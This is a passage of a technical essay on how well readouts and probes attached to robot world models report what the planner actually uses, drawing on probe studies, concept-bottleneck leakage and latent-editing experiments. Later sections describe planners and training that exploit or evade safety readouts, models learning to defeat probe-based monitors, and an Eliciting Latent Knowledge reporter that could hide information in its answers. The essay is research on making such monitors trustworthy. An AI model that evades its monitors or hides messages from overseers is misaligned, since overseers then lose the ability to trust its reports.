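where n is the number of steps in the longest goals and δ is the largest share by which the agent falls short of the best possible success rate. For P = 0.5, n = 51 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1. For an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action, they prove that the method's failure is unavoidable: its choices put no useful limit on P.

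Richens and colleagues' proof assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) makes the same claim for agents that observe only part of that state.

This qualifies the impossibility argument but offers little help with a spill alarm. Richens and colleagues recover the environment's true behaviour, which a sufficiently competent agent can't get far wrong. But people who check a robot's plans are most interested in the cases where the model is wrong. Recovering the agent's own, possibly mistaken, model requires assuming that the agent acts almost optimally according to that model, which is hard to verify from outside.

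### A better model is a different model

Suppose an engineer wants to know why the colour-only robot left its pan on the hot plate. She trains the version with the infrared decoder and reads a clear forecast that the wax will overheat if the pan stays there. The forecast is correct, but it is misleading about the colour-only robot, whose rollouts didn't reliably distinguish lifting the pan from leaving it on the plate.

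A readout fitted to the first robot's frozen latents might forecast badly, which would be more useful for her purpose than if it forecast well. If stronger readouts trained with more labels also failed, she would have good reason to think that the model lacked the prediction and that this was the source of the robot's mistake.

An accurate forecast from the infrared decoder looks the same whether the world model learned it from the decoder or would have made it anyway, so no one can tell which is true from the output alone. In the wax experiment, the difference is visible only because Kim and colleagues also trained a model without the decoder.

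## Testing whether a readout reports what the planner uses

A readout can describe a plan's consequences correctly without describing why the robot chose that plan. Suppose a planner compares two ways of moving a bottle of rice to a shelf. A fast swing spills some rice, and a slow lift doesn't. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance to the goal latent, which is the planner's cost, is the sum of a part along the direction that a linear spill readout uses and a part from the rest of the latent. With invented numbers:

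| Plan | Rest of the latent | Spill direction | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast swing | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Slow lift | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

The planner chooses the slow lift because of the predicted spill. If an engineer erases the spill direction from the predicted latents and the goal latent, the costs become 1.0 for the fast swing and 1.8 for the slow lift, and the planner switches to the fast swing.

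If a spill added only 0.01 to the cost instead of 1.2, the planner would choose the fast swing at a cost of 1.01, and erasing the spill direction would not change that choice. The readout could still report the spill accurately by multiplying the small difference by a large weight.

A joint head can produce this situation by itself. The head loss falls once the head can compute the label from the latent, whether or not anything else depends on that part of the latent. Training can therefore create a *head-only channel*, a direction in the latent that lets the head read the spill but has almost no effect on the planner's cost or the model's other predictions. The dynamics model still learns to predict this direction, so the head can forecast accurately throughout a rollout. LeWorldModel's spreading term discourages directions with very little variation, but its latents have 192 numbers, and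 any one of them may contribute little to the distance between two latents.

A readout fitted to frozen latents can't create such a channel, but it can still pick up information that the planner's distance barely reflects.

### Equal probe scores, unequal planning

*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* shows that a readout's accuracy may reveal little about planning. The researchers trained versions of LeWorldModel with different joint heads, discarded the heads and ran the same planner on each model. They also fitted new linear probes to the frozen latents.

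The inverse-dynamics head computes the robot's action from the latents before and after it. The goal-action head computes the next action in a recorded demonstration from the current latent and the latent of a later frame, which serves as the goal. The researchers call the model trained with both heads DA-LeWM. A further version adds heads for reward and value.

The table gives results for Push-T after one pass through the training data. R² is the share of a quantity's variance that a probe accounts for, so 1 is perfect.

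| Joint heads during training | R², state | R², action | R², goal-action | Rank correlation of costs | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 49.3% |
| Inverse-dynamics | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 64.0% |
| All four | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 71.3% |
| Inverse-dynamics and goal-action (DA-LeWM) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 92.7% |

Each probe's score varies by at most 0.03 across the four models, but planning success varies by 43 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the probe scores would conclude that the heads had almost no effect.

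The rank correlation measures whether the planner's cost puts plans in the right order. For each of 30 pairs of a starting state and a goal, the researchers drew 64 random plans. They computed each plan's cost in the latent space, then ran the plan in the simulator and measured how far the real final state was from the goal. If d is the difference between a plan's two ranks and n is the number of plans, then, without ties,

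rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

The planner selects plans by rank, so only their order matters. With four plans, swapping the best two in one ranking gives a Spearman correlation of 1 − 6 × 2/60 = 0.8 with the original, while swapping the best and the worst gives 1 − 6 × 18/60 = −0.8.

The researchers also derive a condition under which the order must be right. Suppose that each unit of real distance corresponds to between μ and L units of latent distance, and that the last predicted latent is at most ε away from the latent of the real outcome. A plan with real distance c then has a latent distance between μc − ε and Lc + ε. Plan i is certain to rank ahead of plan j if

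μcⱼ > Lcᵢ + 2ε

For example, with μ = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.5, a plan that ends 1 unit from the goal is certain to rank above any plan that ends more than 3 units away, but it may rank below one that ends 1.2 units away. The condition doesn't concern whether a probe can recover the state, so a model can have good probe scores and still rank plans badly. The researchers didn't measure μ, L or ε for their models.

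Action heads could improve the ranking because they constrain how latents differ from one another. The inverse-dynamics head can recover an action from two successive latents only if the change between them reflects the action. The correlation between the size of the action and the size of the latent change rose from −0.03 without heads to 0.38 with the inverse-dynamics head and 0.43 with both, although the direction of the change could have carried the information instead. The goal-action head takes the current latent and the goal latent as input, so its gradient shapes the relation between a state and a goal, which the planner's distance also measures.

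This explanation accounts for only part of the result. The model with just the inverse-dynamics head ranks random plans as well as DA-LeWM does, yet it succeeds 29 percentage points less often. The ranking of the best plans doesn't explain the gap either, because the rank correlation among the 30 plans left at the end of the search was close to zero for every model. The real cost in these tests also included the agent's velocity, which doesn't count towards success on the task.

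The researchers trained each model in the table only once. Their three random seeds varied the evaluation, with 50 trials each, so the results don't show how much success rates would vary between training runs. The result also depends on the weight of the goal-action head: success was 63.3% at 0.03, 92.7% at 0.1 and 89.3% at 0.3. The four-head model can't show whether reward and value heads help or harm, because the researchers constructed their own substitute targets for these heads, and the Push-T targets used the wrong coordinates of the state.

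After ten passes through the data, DA-LeWM reached 98.7% on Push-T, compared with a published 96% for LeWorldModel. The heads may therefore have mainly helped the model learn a useful geometry sooner. Even so, a probe recovers the state well from an early model with which the planner fails half the time.

### Concept bottlenecks, where the answer has to use the readout

The closest controlled comparison of training orders comes from image classifiers, so it applies to world models only by analogy. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied networks that first estimate human-chosen concepts, such as "bone spur" in a knee x-ray, and then compute their answer from these estimates alone. An engineer can therefore replace an estimate and see whether the answer changes.

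They trained these networks in three ways:

- In independent training, one network learns to estimate the concepts, and another learns to compute the answer from the true concepts.
- In sequential training, the concept network learns first, and the answer network then learns from its estimates.
- In joint training, both networks learn together from a weighted sum of the two losses.

On x-rays, the three versions graded arthritis about equally well, with errors of 0.435, 0.418 and 0.418. When Koh and colleagues replaced all ten estimates with the true values, the independent version did best, since its answer network had learned from true values. In a joint version with a concept weight of only 0.01, the true values slightly increased the error because its answer network had learned to rely on estimates that encoded something other than the labeled concepts.

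A spill head differs from these bottlenecks because the planner doesn't receive its output. Koh and colleagues also trained a classifier with the concept head beside the path to the answer, an arrangement much closer to a spill head. They point out that changing this head's output can't affect the answer, because no other part of the model takes it as input. Testing whether such a model uses a concept requires editing the shared latent.

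They also fitted linear probes to an ordinary classifier, the counterpart of a frozen readout. The probes estimated the x-ray concepts with an error of 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. Training with concept labels made the concepts easier to read, but the two errors were measured on different models.

#### Leakage

A concept estimate can also carry information beyond the concept. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines this *leakage* as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts alone.

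In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested whether a concept estimate carries extra information by giving x-ray models only one concept at a time. A network that received the concept's true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models, which used their own estimate of the concept, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. A single estimate must therefore have carried much more information about the diagnosis than the concept it was named after. The errors of sequential and independent models were closer to those of the network given the true value.

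But separate training doesn't rule out leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to recognise the handwritten digits 4 and 5 using images that contained neither. They then froze it and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two outputs. The true concept labels are always "no" for these images, so they can't help with this task. Accuracy should therefore have been 50%, but it was 69%. The first network's probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how much the digit looks like a 4, so it carries some information about which digit it is.

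Joint training can add further information to the outputs. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the model had labels and outputs for only two. It separated the classes almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 where guessing scores 0.5. A network given the true values of the two concepts scored 0.875. Each of the jointly trained model's two outputs also carried information about the missing concept.

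Ordinary accuracy scores can miss all of this. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compares two jointly trained models of simple coloured shapes, one with a concept weight of 0.1 and the other with a weight of 0.01. Both estimated the concepts and the answer with perfect accuracy. When Parisini and colleagues inserted the true concept values, the model with the 0.1 weight did as well as an answer network trained on true values, while the model with the 0.01 weight did 67 percentage points worse.

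They warn that a model may pass this test and still have leakage, though a drop in accuracy does show that there is leakage.

Leakage and a head-only channel are different failures. With leakage, the answer depends on the concept estimate, but the estimate also contains information beyond the named concept. With a head-only channel, the readout may represent exactly the named concept, but the planner doesn't use it. In world models too, measuring accuracy can't reveal either failure, but editing the relevant numbers can. The effect sizes probably don't carry over to world models, since these classifiers don't predict a future or choose among plans.

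#### Training a model to respond to edits

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is not always a fault. People can rarely list every concept a task needs, so a model without leakage may be too inaccurate to use. On bird photographs with 22 labelled concepts, an independent bottleneck identified 47.6% of species correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabelled units reached 73.3% and still responded properly when true concepts were inserted.

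The model responded because it had been trained with an extra loss term that rewarded it for giving the right answer after the true concepts had been inserted. The same term even made an ordinary classifier respond to edits of 22 chosen neurons, although no loss had trained those neurons to match the concepts.

An engineer could train a world model in a similar way, so that its plans respond to edits of the spill direction. A successful edit would then be good evidence that this model uses the direction, but little evidence about whether a model trained without the extra term would use it.

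*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) compared joint concept training with a stop-gradient version in a simulated cooking game and found comparable final rewards. This suggests that the jointly trained agents didn't rely on extra information hidden in the concept estimates to earn their reward, although reward alone is an indirect test. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a world model with a concept bottleneck. In one example, setting the value for "Moka Pot" to zero and the value for "Pan" to one made the moka pots fade from the predicted image and a pan appear. That bottleneck was designed to make the prediction depend on the concepts, but nothing guarantees that a planner's predictions depend on the output of a spill head beside it.

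### A sequence of tests

Engineers who have a world model with a joint spill head can find out what its reports mean in four steps:

1. Train a plain twin, and train several copies of both models, because random initialisation alone will produce differences.
2. Fit new frozen readouts for spills to both models, with the usual checks on the readouts' capacity and baselines.
3. Give both models the same starting images and candidate plans, and compare their predictions, rankings and choices.
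4. Edit the spill direction in the latent, and check whether the rest of the predicted future and the chosen action change.

The second step shows whether the head added information about spills, but not whether it changed the planner's behaviour, as the nearly identical probe scores on Push-T show. The third step is therefore needed even if both readouts are equally accurate.

Each model has its own latent coordinates, so distances between latents from different models are meaningless. Engineers can instead compare how the models rank the same plans. If the rankings of two plain twins have a correlation of 0.80, and those of a plain twin and a jointly trained model have a correlation of 0.78, the head has changed the rankings little more than a new random seed would. If the second correlation were 0.45, the head would have changed the rankings considerably. Running the chosen plans in a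 simulator would show whether the change was an improvement.

Espinosa Zarlenga used a similar baseline for his bird classifiers, comparing the five concepts that mattered most to each answer. Two independent models with different seeds shared 4.45 of these five on average, and his leaky model shared 4.31 with an independent one. Without the extra training term, the overlap was 2.01.

#### How to edit the latent

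Let u be a vector of length 1 along the weights of a linear spill readout, and let m be the average latent. The two basic edits are

erase: z′ = z − (u·(z − m))u

shift: z′ = z + δu

Erasing gives every latent the same value along u, so the readout can no longer distinguish a spill from a clean plate. Shifting moves the latent towards "spill" or "no spill" by δ.

Editing a latent in the middle of a rollout tests how the dynamics model responds. If the edit makes the latent at step 8 represent a spill, the later latents should represent a lighter bottle. Editing the last predicted latents, just before the planner computes its costs, tests whether the edit affects the choice of action. To erase information, the engineer also has to edit the goal latent. LeWorldModel's dynamics model receives up to three successive latents, so editing only one of them may leave the old information in the others.

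If erasing u changes nothing, the planner may still be using another copy of the same information. The engineer should therefore fit a new readout to the edited latents. If the new readout detects the spill with 90% accuracy, the erasure was incomplete, and the lack of an effect is little evidence about whether the planner uses information about the spill. If the new readout does no better than guessing, the lack of an effect is much stronger evidence that the planner doesn't use that information.

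An edit can also change the plan for reasons other than the spill. The direction u may encode the bottle's tilt as well as the spill, or the edit may produce a latent unlike any the model has encountered. Edits of the same size in random directions show how sensitive the planner is to disturbance in general. Readouts for tilt and position show whether the edit changed those too.

*Prism* (2026) shows why it matters what exactly an edit removes. Its Go-playing agent assigns each position to a concept and uses that concept to choose a move. Removing one concept, which applied in 15.4% of positions, reduced the agent's win rate against the program GnuGo from 100% to 51.8%. Removing any one of 60 others lowered it by less than five percentage points. But "removing" a concept meant playing random legal moves whenever it applied. The large drop therefore shows that good moves matter in those positions,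 but doesn't show that one particular piece of information guided them.

### Five verdicts, with invented numbers

Suppose engineers test five robots, each with a spill head trained jointly with its world model. In all five, a readout fitted to the frozen world model detects spills with 95% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

The engineers shift latents from "no spill" to "spill" halfway through a rollout. A separate readout of the bottle's weight shows whether the model then predicts a lighter bottle at the end. The engineers check that the shift doesn't directly change the weight readout at the step where they apply it. In a second test, they erase the spill direction just before the planner computes its costs and count how often it chooses a different action. Edits in random directions reduce the predicted weight in 3% of rollouts and change the action in 2% of trials. All the numbers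 are invented.

| Robot | Readout accuracy on plain twin | Predicted weight falls | Chosen action changes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 88% | 41% | The twin also contains the information, and this robot's planner uses it |
| B | 52% | 85% | 38% | The head added the information, and the planner uses it |
| C | 52% | 3% | 2% | Head-only channel |
| D | 92% | 87% | 3% | The model predicts the spill's effects, but the planner ignores the spill |
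| E | 92% | 4% | 2% | The information is readable, but neither later predictions nor the planner use it |

For robot A, "it avoided the fast swing because of the predicted spill" is a reasonable explanation only in the trials where erasing the spill direction changed the choice. In the other 59%, the planner would have chosen the same action anyway. The engineers would have to repeat the edits on the plain twin before saying that it also uses the information.

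Robot B's head describes robot B equally well, but not the plain twin, whose latents seem to contain no information about spills.

Robot C's head is just as accurate and can still serve as an alarm. But if it predicts a spill, the engineers learn nothing about why the planner proposed that action. They also can't assume that a more accurate head would make the robot more careful.

With robot D, the dynamics model uses the spill in its other predictions, but the distance to the goal hardly depends on it. This could happen if the goal picture mainly specifies where the bottle should stand. The natural remedy is to change what the planner minimizes, since the model already predicts the spill.

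Robot E might store a stain that appears on the plate whenever rice has spilled. A readout can detect the stain, but the rest of the model doesn't use it. A frozen readout on the plain twin would have detected it too, so the joint head isn't the cause.

If the readout had failed on both models, the engineers couldn't have reached any of these verdicts.

If a readout is fitted to a finished model that never had a joint head, there is no twin to train. The edits are still necessary, because robots D and E show that the planner can leave information unused even when the head didn't add it.

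### An edit that changed an agent's plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) made such edits to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid and can't pull a box back. The agent is a recurrent network without a separate world model or planner. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for each grid square.

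Bush and colleagues fitted linear probes to these numbers after training. One probe recovers whether the agent will later step onto a square and from which direction, and another recovers whether a box will leave the square and in which direction. The second is a predicted consequence, like a spill. Both probes did far better than similar probes given the game board itself, so they weren't simply computing the plan from the position.

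To test whether the agent uses this information, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same solution. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added vectors of similar size from untrained, random probes.

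| Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors clearly did more than disturb the network. The comparison with random vectors matters because the random ones sent the agent along the long route in roughly 30% of levels in five of the six tests. Their effect varied greatly between random probes.

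In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan recovered by the probes changed along with the agent's behaviour. The change in the plan is weaker evidence than the change in behaviour, because they used the same probes to make the edit and to read the plan, but didn't need probes to observe the behaviour.

Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that even when a probe finds a concept, it is unclear how to change that concept alone in the model's activations. The Sokoban edits show that this is sometimes possible. It probably helps that the agent keeps the information about each square in a known place. A world model with one 192-number latent for the whole scene has no known place for the information about each part of the scene.

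These experiments show that the agent responds to the added vectors, but a network may respond to a strong artificial signal even if it relies less on that information in normal play. Erasing the same directions in ordinary levels would test how much the agent relies on them. The 200 levels of each type are also rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

### Used, but perhaps not believed

A representation can change the plan without being the model's estimate of what is true. A kitchen robot might represent what a human coworker expects, because the coworker's movements depend on it. If the coworker wrongly thinks a bottle is empty, the robot's latent could contain both "full" and "the coworker expects empty". Erasing either could change the plan, and in most training examples the coworker's expectation would match the bottle's actual state. A readout could therefore learn to report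 the expectation and still pass every test above. Telling the two apart requires examples in which the coworker is wrong. This problem seems unlikely in a small model of blocks and balls, but is more realistic in a world model that has to predict people.

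## What happens when something optimises the readout's output

Editing a latent shows only what a robot uses on the plans that engineers tested. A readout that did well on those plans can become much less reliable once a process starts to favour particular outputs. How it fails depends on what that process can change.

A joint head's own loss favours accurate outputs. Its gradient with respect to the latent is (p − label) × w, where p is the predicted spill probability and w is the head's weights. Training on this loss raises p on frames that show a spill and lowers it on clean ones, which makes the latent easier to read without favouring either answer.

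A planner that has to avoid spills searches for actions that give a low spill probability at the readout. It may try many action sequences, or follow a gradient from the readout back through the dynamics model to the actions. Both methods change only the actions, not the weights of the world model or the readout. The planner can reach a low output with a plan that doesn't spill, or with one whose spill probability the readout underestimates.

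A training signal can favour low outputs too. Suppose engineers add a penalty β × p to the world model's loss. The gradient with respect to the latent is β × p(1 − p) × w. With p = 0.3 and β = 1, this is 0.21w, and the update lowers the probability. The label doesn't appear in this gradient, so the update is the same whether or not rice has spilled.

| Set-up | Training for accuracy changes the latent | A search can find the readout's errors | Training for a low score changes the latent |
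|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen or detached readout, only displayed | No | No | No |
| Joint head, only displayed | Yes | No | No |
| Frozen or detached readout that ranks or vetoes plans | No | Yes | No |
| Joint head that ranks or vetoes plans | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any readout whose harm score is part of the model's training loss | Only with a joint head | Only if it also ranks or vetoes plans | Yes |

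"Only displayed" means that nobody acts on the output. A person who rejects plans until the planner proposes one with a low score is using the output to search. In the last row, freezing the readout's weights doesn't help, because the penalty's gradient still passes through the readout and changes the model.

### How a planner finds errors

Suppose a readout misses 1% of the plans that would spill rice. If a planner considers 300 such plans and the misses are independent, there is about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) that the readout scores at least one of them as safe. Careless plans are often faster, so a planner that picks the fastest plan with a safe score will tend to pick a missed one. A planner like LeWorldModel's, which samples new plans near the best ones so far, would then concentrate its search around that plan. None of this changes the readout's accuracy on random plans.

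This calculation applies to both joint heads and frozen readouts. A joint head may make fewer errors, so the planner would have to search longer to find one.

The error can also lie in the world model. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) train a failure classifier jointly with a Dreamer-style world model on a fixed set of recordings. In their simplest example, a simulated car has to stay out of a purple rectangle, but the car never enters it in the recordings. When a rollout takes the car into the rectangle, the car jumps to a safe place in the next predicted image.

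The classifier then outputs "safe", which is correct for the latent it receives. A frozen readout would receive the same kind of latent, so it would almost certainly output "safe" too. This is an inference, because Seo and colleagues didn't test a frozen readout.

The search enters when they compute a backup policy inside the model's rollouts, much as Kim and colleagues did for the pan of wax. Let ℓ(z) be a safety score that is negative when the classifier detects a failure. Leaving out a discount factor, the safety value of a latent is

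V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(ẑ′)}

where ẑ′ is the latent that the model predicts after action a. V(z) is therefore the lowest safety score the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can.

The maximum over actions picks out optimistic errors. As an invented example, suppose the current score is 0.5 and the robot has three possible actions, which lead to latents with values of −0.4, −0.2 and 0.6. If all three values are right, the robot is safe. If the 0.6 comes from an imagined jump out of danger, the current state's true value may be −0.2, but the formula gives 0.5. The same error then raises the values of earlier states, and the backup policy learns to choose the action that leads to the imagined jump.

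#### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Checking whether the predicted latent looks unusual doesn't solve this, because the safe place imagined for the car looks ordinary. Seo and colleagues compared detectors on a version of the car task whose recordings contained no failures. When the detector examined only the latent, the resulting safety value identified 56% of unsafe states. When the same kind of detector examined the latent and the action together, it identified 87%.

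Their own detector, which reached 95%, uses an ensemble of small networks that learn to predict the next latent after the world model's weights have been fixed. Each outputs a Gaussian distribution. The uncertainty u of a step is

u = entropy of the averaged distribution − average entropy of the individual distributions

If five networks output the same wide Gaussian, they all predict a random outcome, and u is 0. If they output equally wide Gaussians that are far apart, u is log 5, or about 1.6. So u rises when experience is missing and is mostly unaffected by randomness in the environment.

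A step counts as a failure when u exceeds a threshold ε. To include this in the search, they replace the safety score with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where κ is a positive constant. The threshold comes from held-out recordings, through a conformal procedure like the one for the rice bottle. Since nobody can collect examples of everything unfamiliar, the procedure limits only how often familiar trajectories trigger the alarm. It doesn't guarantee that unfamiliar ones will. The choice of threshold matters a great deal: raising it by 0.3 in the car task reduced the share of unsafe states recognised from 95% to 43%.

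Seo and colleagues then tested a simulated robot arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. The top block must end up resting on the bottom one. The table gives results from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Safety filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Failure classifier | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Classifier and u | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
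| Classifier and plain variance across the ensemble | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The correction cut failures by a third, but the filter overrode the robot five times as often, and one attempt in five still failed. Using plain variance, which also increases with randomness, prevented slightly more failures, but the robot ran out of time in more than a quarter of its attempts.

The world model's loss on the trajectories the robot actually followed is a rough sign of how unfamiliar those trajectories were. The loss was 59.3 without a filter and 60.2 with the classifier alone, so the classifier by itself did nothing to keep the robot where its model was reliable. With the corrected filter, the loss was 43.1.

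The search can also exploit the ensemble. The ensemble's networks are separate from the world model, and their predictions may agree on a step that the world model predicts wrongly. A search for low u will favour such steps. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a separate ensemble may not capture the world model's own uncertainty, and that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations.

Engineers can also execute some of the plans that the search finds, label the outcomes and train again. If the readout misread an accurate prediction, they only need to refit the readout. If the dynamics model wrongly predicted that a plan would reach a safe state, they have to retrain the dynamics model, because new labels can't help the readout distinguish a falsely predicted safe state from a real one when both have the same latents.

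### Training the model towards a low score

When a world model learns from recordings, the outcomes are already fixed. A penalty on predicted harm can't prevent a recorded spill, so training can reduce the penalty only by changing how the model represents the spill or how the head reads that representation.

For a frame with a spill, suppose the loss consists of the head's cross-entropy and the penalty:

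−log p + βp

For β above 1, the minimum is at p = 1/β. With β = 5, the head learns to give a probability of 0.2 to a spill that is certain to happen, assuming the world-model loss doesn't interfere. Its probability for clean frames goes to 0. The head still ranks every spill above every clean frame, but an alarm with a threshold of 0.5 never goes off. If the readout's weights are fixed and only the encoder changes, no head loss opposes the penalty, and only the world-model loss limits how far the latent moves.

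A model that produces its own behaviour can also lower the score by behaving better. Language models can do this because the probe reads the same network that chooses the words. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) describe a general form of training against a probe, in which engineers subtract a multiple of the probe's score from the reward. They planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of a language model's training data, and subtracting the score made the planted trait less common in the model's responses.

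The same subtraction would have a different effect on Seo and colleagues' robot. Its backup policy is a separate network that takes latents as input, so a penalty that trains only the policy leaves the world model unchanged. The policy may learn to exploit the readout's errors, but the penalty doesn't make the readout miss a spill by changing how the latents encode it. Which problem to expect depends on which weights the penalty's gradient updates.

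#### Probes for toxic language

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) measured how well probes work after such training. They used Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, so the results apply to world models only by analogy. Linear probes on one of its layers estimated whether a response was toxic, and a separate text classifier supplied the labels.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce toxic comments from the internet while a penalty discouraged activations that the probe scored as toxic. The probe's weights were fixed, but the gradient passed through the probe into the model, as in the spill example.

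In preference training, the model generated five responses to each prompt. A probe selected the least and most toxic responses, and training made the least toxic one more likely relative to the most toxic one. No gradient passed through the probe, but its selections still determined what the model learned. For comparison, Wehner and Fritz also trained with pairs selected by the text classifier.

They measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random toxic response higher than a random non-toxic one. Guessing gives 0.5. "Held-out probes" were fitted before the training but not used in it, and "refitted probes" were fitted to the model's activations after the training.

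| Training | Toxic responses | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Preferences, text classifier selects | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences, one probe selects | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences, ten probes select | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Probes stayed informative after both kinds of training against them. In supervised fine-tuning, the probe that supplied the penalty had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 without a penalty. The model may have learned to evade that probe slightly, but a refitted probe did as well as before.

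The only large drop came from preference training with the text classifier, where no probe influenced the model. Further training can therefore make a property harder to read even when it doesn't optimise a readout. An engineer who continues to train a world model should retest its old readouts, whatever the new training signal is.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training with a probe favours keeping the distinction the probe relies on, but they didn't test this. Their results are noisy and come from one random seed. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 14% is three responses. They also can't tell whether the model stopped forming toxic content internally or only stopped writing it.

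AUC also hides the failure in the spill example, where the ranking was perfect but the alarm never sounded. Wehner and Fritz believe that fine-tuning lowered the probe's scores for both toxic and harmless text but mostly kept their order. If so, a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy, but someone would first have to notice that the old one no longer works, which requires new labelled examples.

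These mild results don't settle the matter, since Wehner and Fritz cite other studies in which models learned to defeat a fixed monitor.

### Adding a reporter to an existing predictor

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions, and a very capable planner searches for actions whose forecasts people will approve of. Some of these actions protect the diamond, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their forecasts look just as good.

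The predictor needs information about tampering to forecast what a tampered camera will show. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a second head, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train the reporter on simple situations in which people are sure of the answer, and they hope it will also answer correctly about plans that people can't follow. They worry most that the reporter will instead learn to give the answer a person would give after watching the forecast. They think joint training would almost inevitably let it reuse the predictor's model of people to do this.

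Their problem statement doesn't require freezing the predictor, although this can look like an argument for doing so. A solution may train the predictor and reporter together on a modified loss, or train the predictor first and then fine-tune it. The model has to run about as fast as the original and predict about as well when nobody asks it a question.

A model can predict as well as the original without being the same model. Equal prediction is enough for Christiano and colleagues, who want to build a system whose own answers people can trust, but not for an engineer who wants to know what the original predictor represented.

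As a practical precaution, they would train several different reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any one of them reports tampering. This is a strong defence against a search if the reporters' errors are independent. Three readouts that each miss 1% of dangerous plans would then all miss only one dangerous plan in a million. But the errors aren't independent if all three read the same faulty prediction. In the example of the car that jumps out of the rectangle, any number of readouts could all classify it as safe.

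#### Routing the forecast through the answers

Another proposal makes the forecast depend on the reporter. The reporter sees the first part of a video and answers questions about it. A second network must predict the rest of the video from these answers alone. If the reporter's answer is that the diamond is safe when a thief has already taken it, the forecast will be wrong, and the prediction loss will train the reporter to correct its answer. The reporter is also trained on questions that people have answered, which is meant to keep its language close to ordinary usage.

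In this design, the prediction depends on the reporter's answers, whereas it need not depend on the output of a spill head attached beside the dynamics model. But the prediction loss rewards answers that help the second network, even if they are false. The second network might query the reporter only for what was in the original video and then do all the interpretation itself.

The reporter could also hide information in its answers, for example by choosing between two phrasings with the same meaning or by giving arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. Twenty such yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million scenes. Researchers have measured the same leakage in image classifiers with concept bottlenecks, but language offers many more places to hide information.

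The proposed countermeasures are penalties for long, unpredictable or unnatural answers. A penalty on unpredictability works if hidden messages make the answers more varied than true answers would be. It may fail if true answers vary just as much, and its supporters accept that it doesn't solve the problem in general. A penalty on length may lead the model to leave out details that the forecast needs, which would make it less accurate than an ordinary predictor.

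### Where wrong labels end up

Training a readout for accuracy pushes it to match its labels, including any that people got wrong. These mistakes affect only the readout if it is trained on frozen or detached latents, but they also change the world model if the two are trained jointly.

Suppose labellers mistake glare on a clean plate for rice, and half of all clean frames have glare. If a frozen latent separates spills from clean plates but contains no information about glare, the best readout gives every clean frame a spill probability of 0.5. The readout is bad, but the world model's predictions haven't changed, so engineers can correct the labels and fit a new readout to the same latents.

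A joint head would send the encoder a gradient of (p − 1) × w for clean frames with glare, which raises the score, and p × w for other clean frames, which lowers it. The encoder therefore learns to detect glare, and the head can then output 1 for plates with glare and 0 for other clean plates, so its loss on these labels falls to zero. If the test labels contain the same mistake, the joint head will look much better than the frozen readout, even though it now outputs 1 for a spill that never happened.

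The mistake can then spread to other predictions. Yu and colleagues' theorem applies to wrong labels as well as right ones. Under its assumptions, the encoder would have to represent where the lamp is, because the lamp causes the glare. Glare would also change the distances between latents, so the planner might avoid a clean plate under the lamp.

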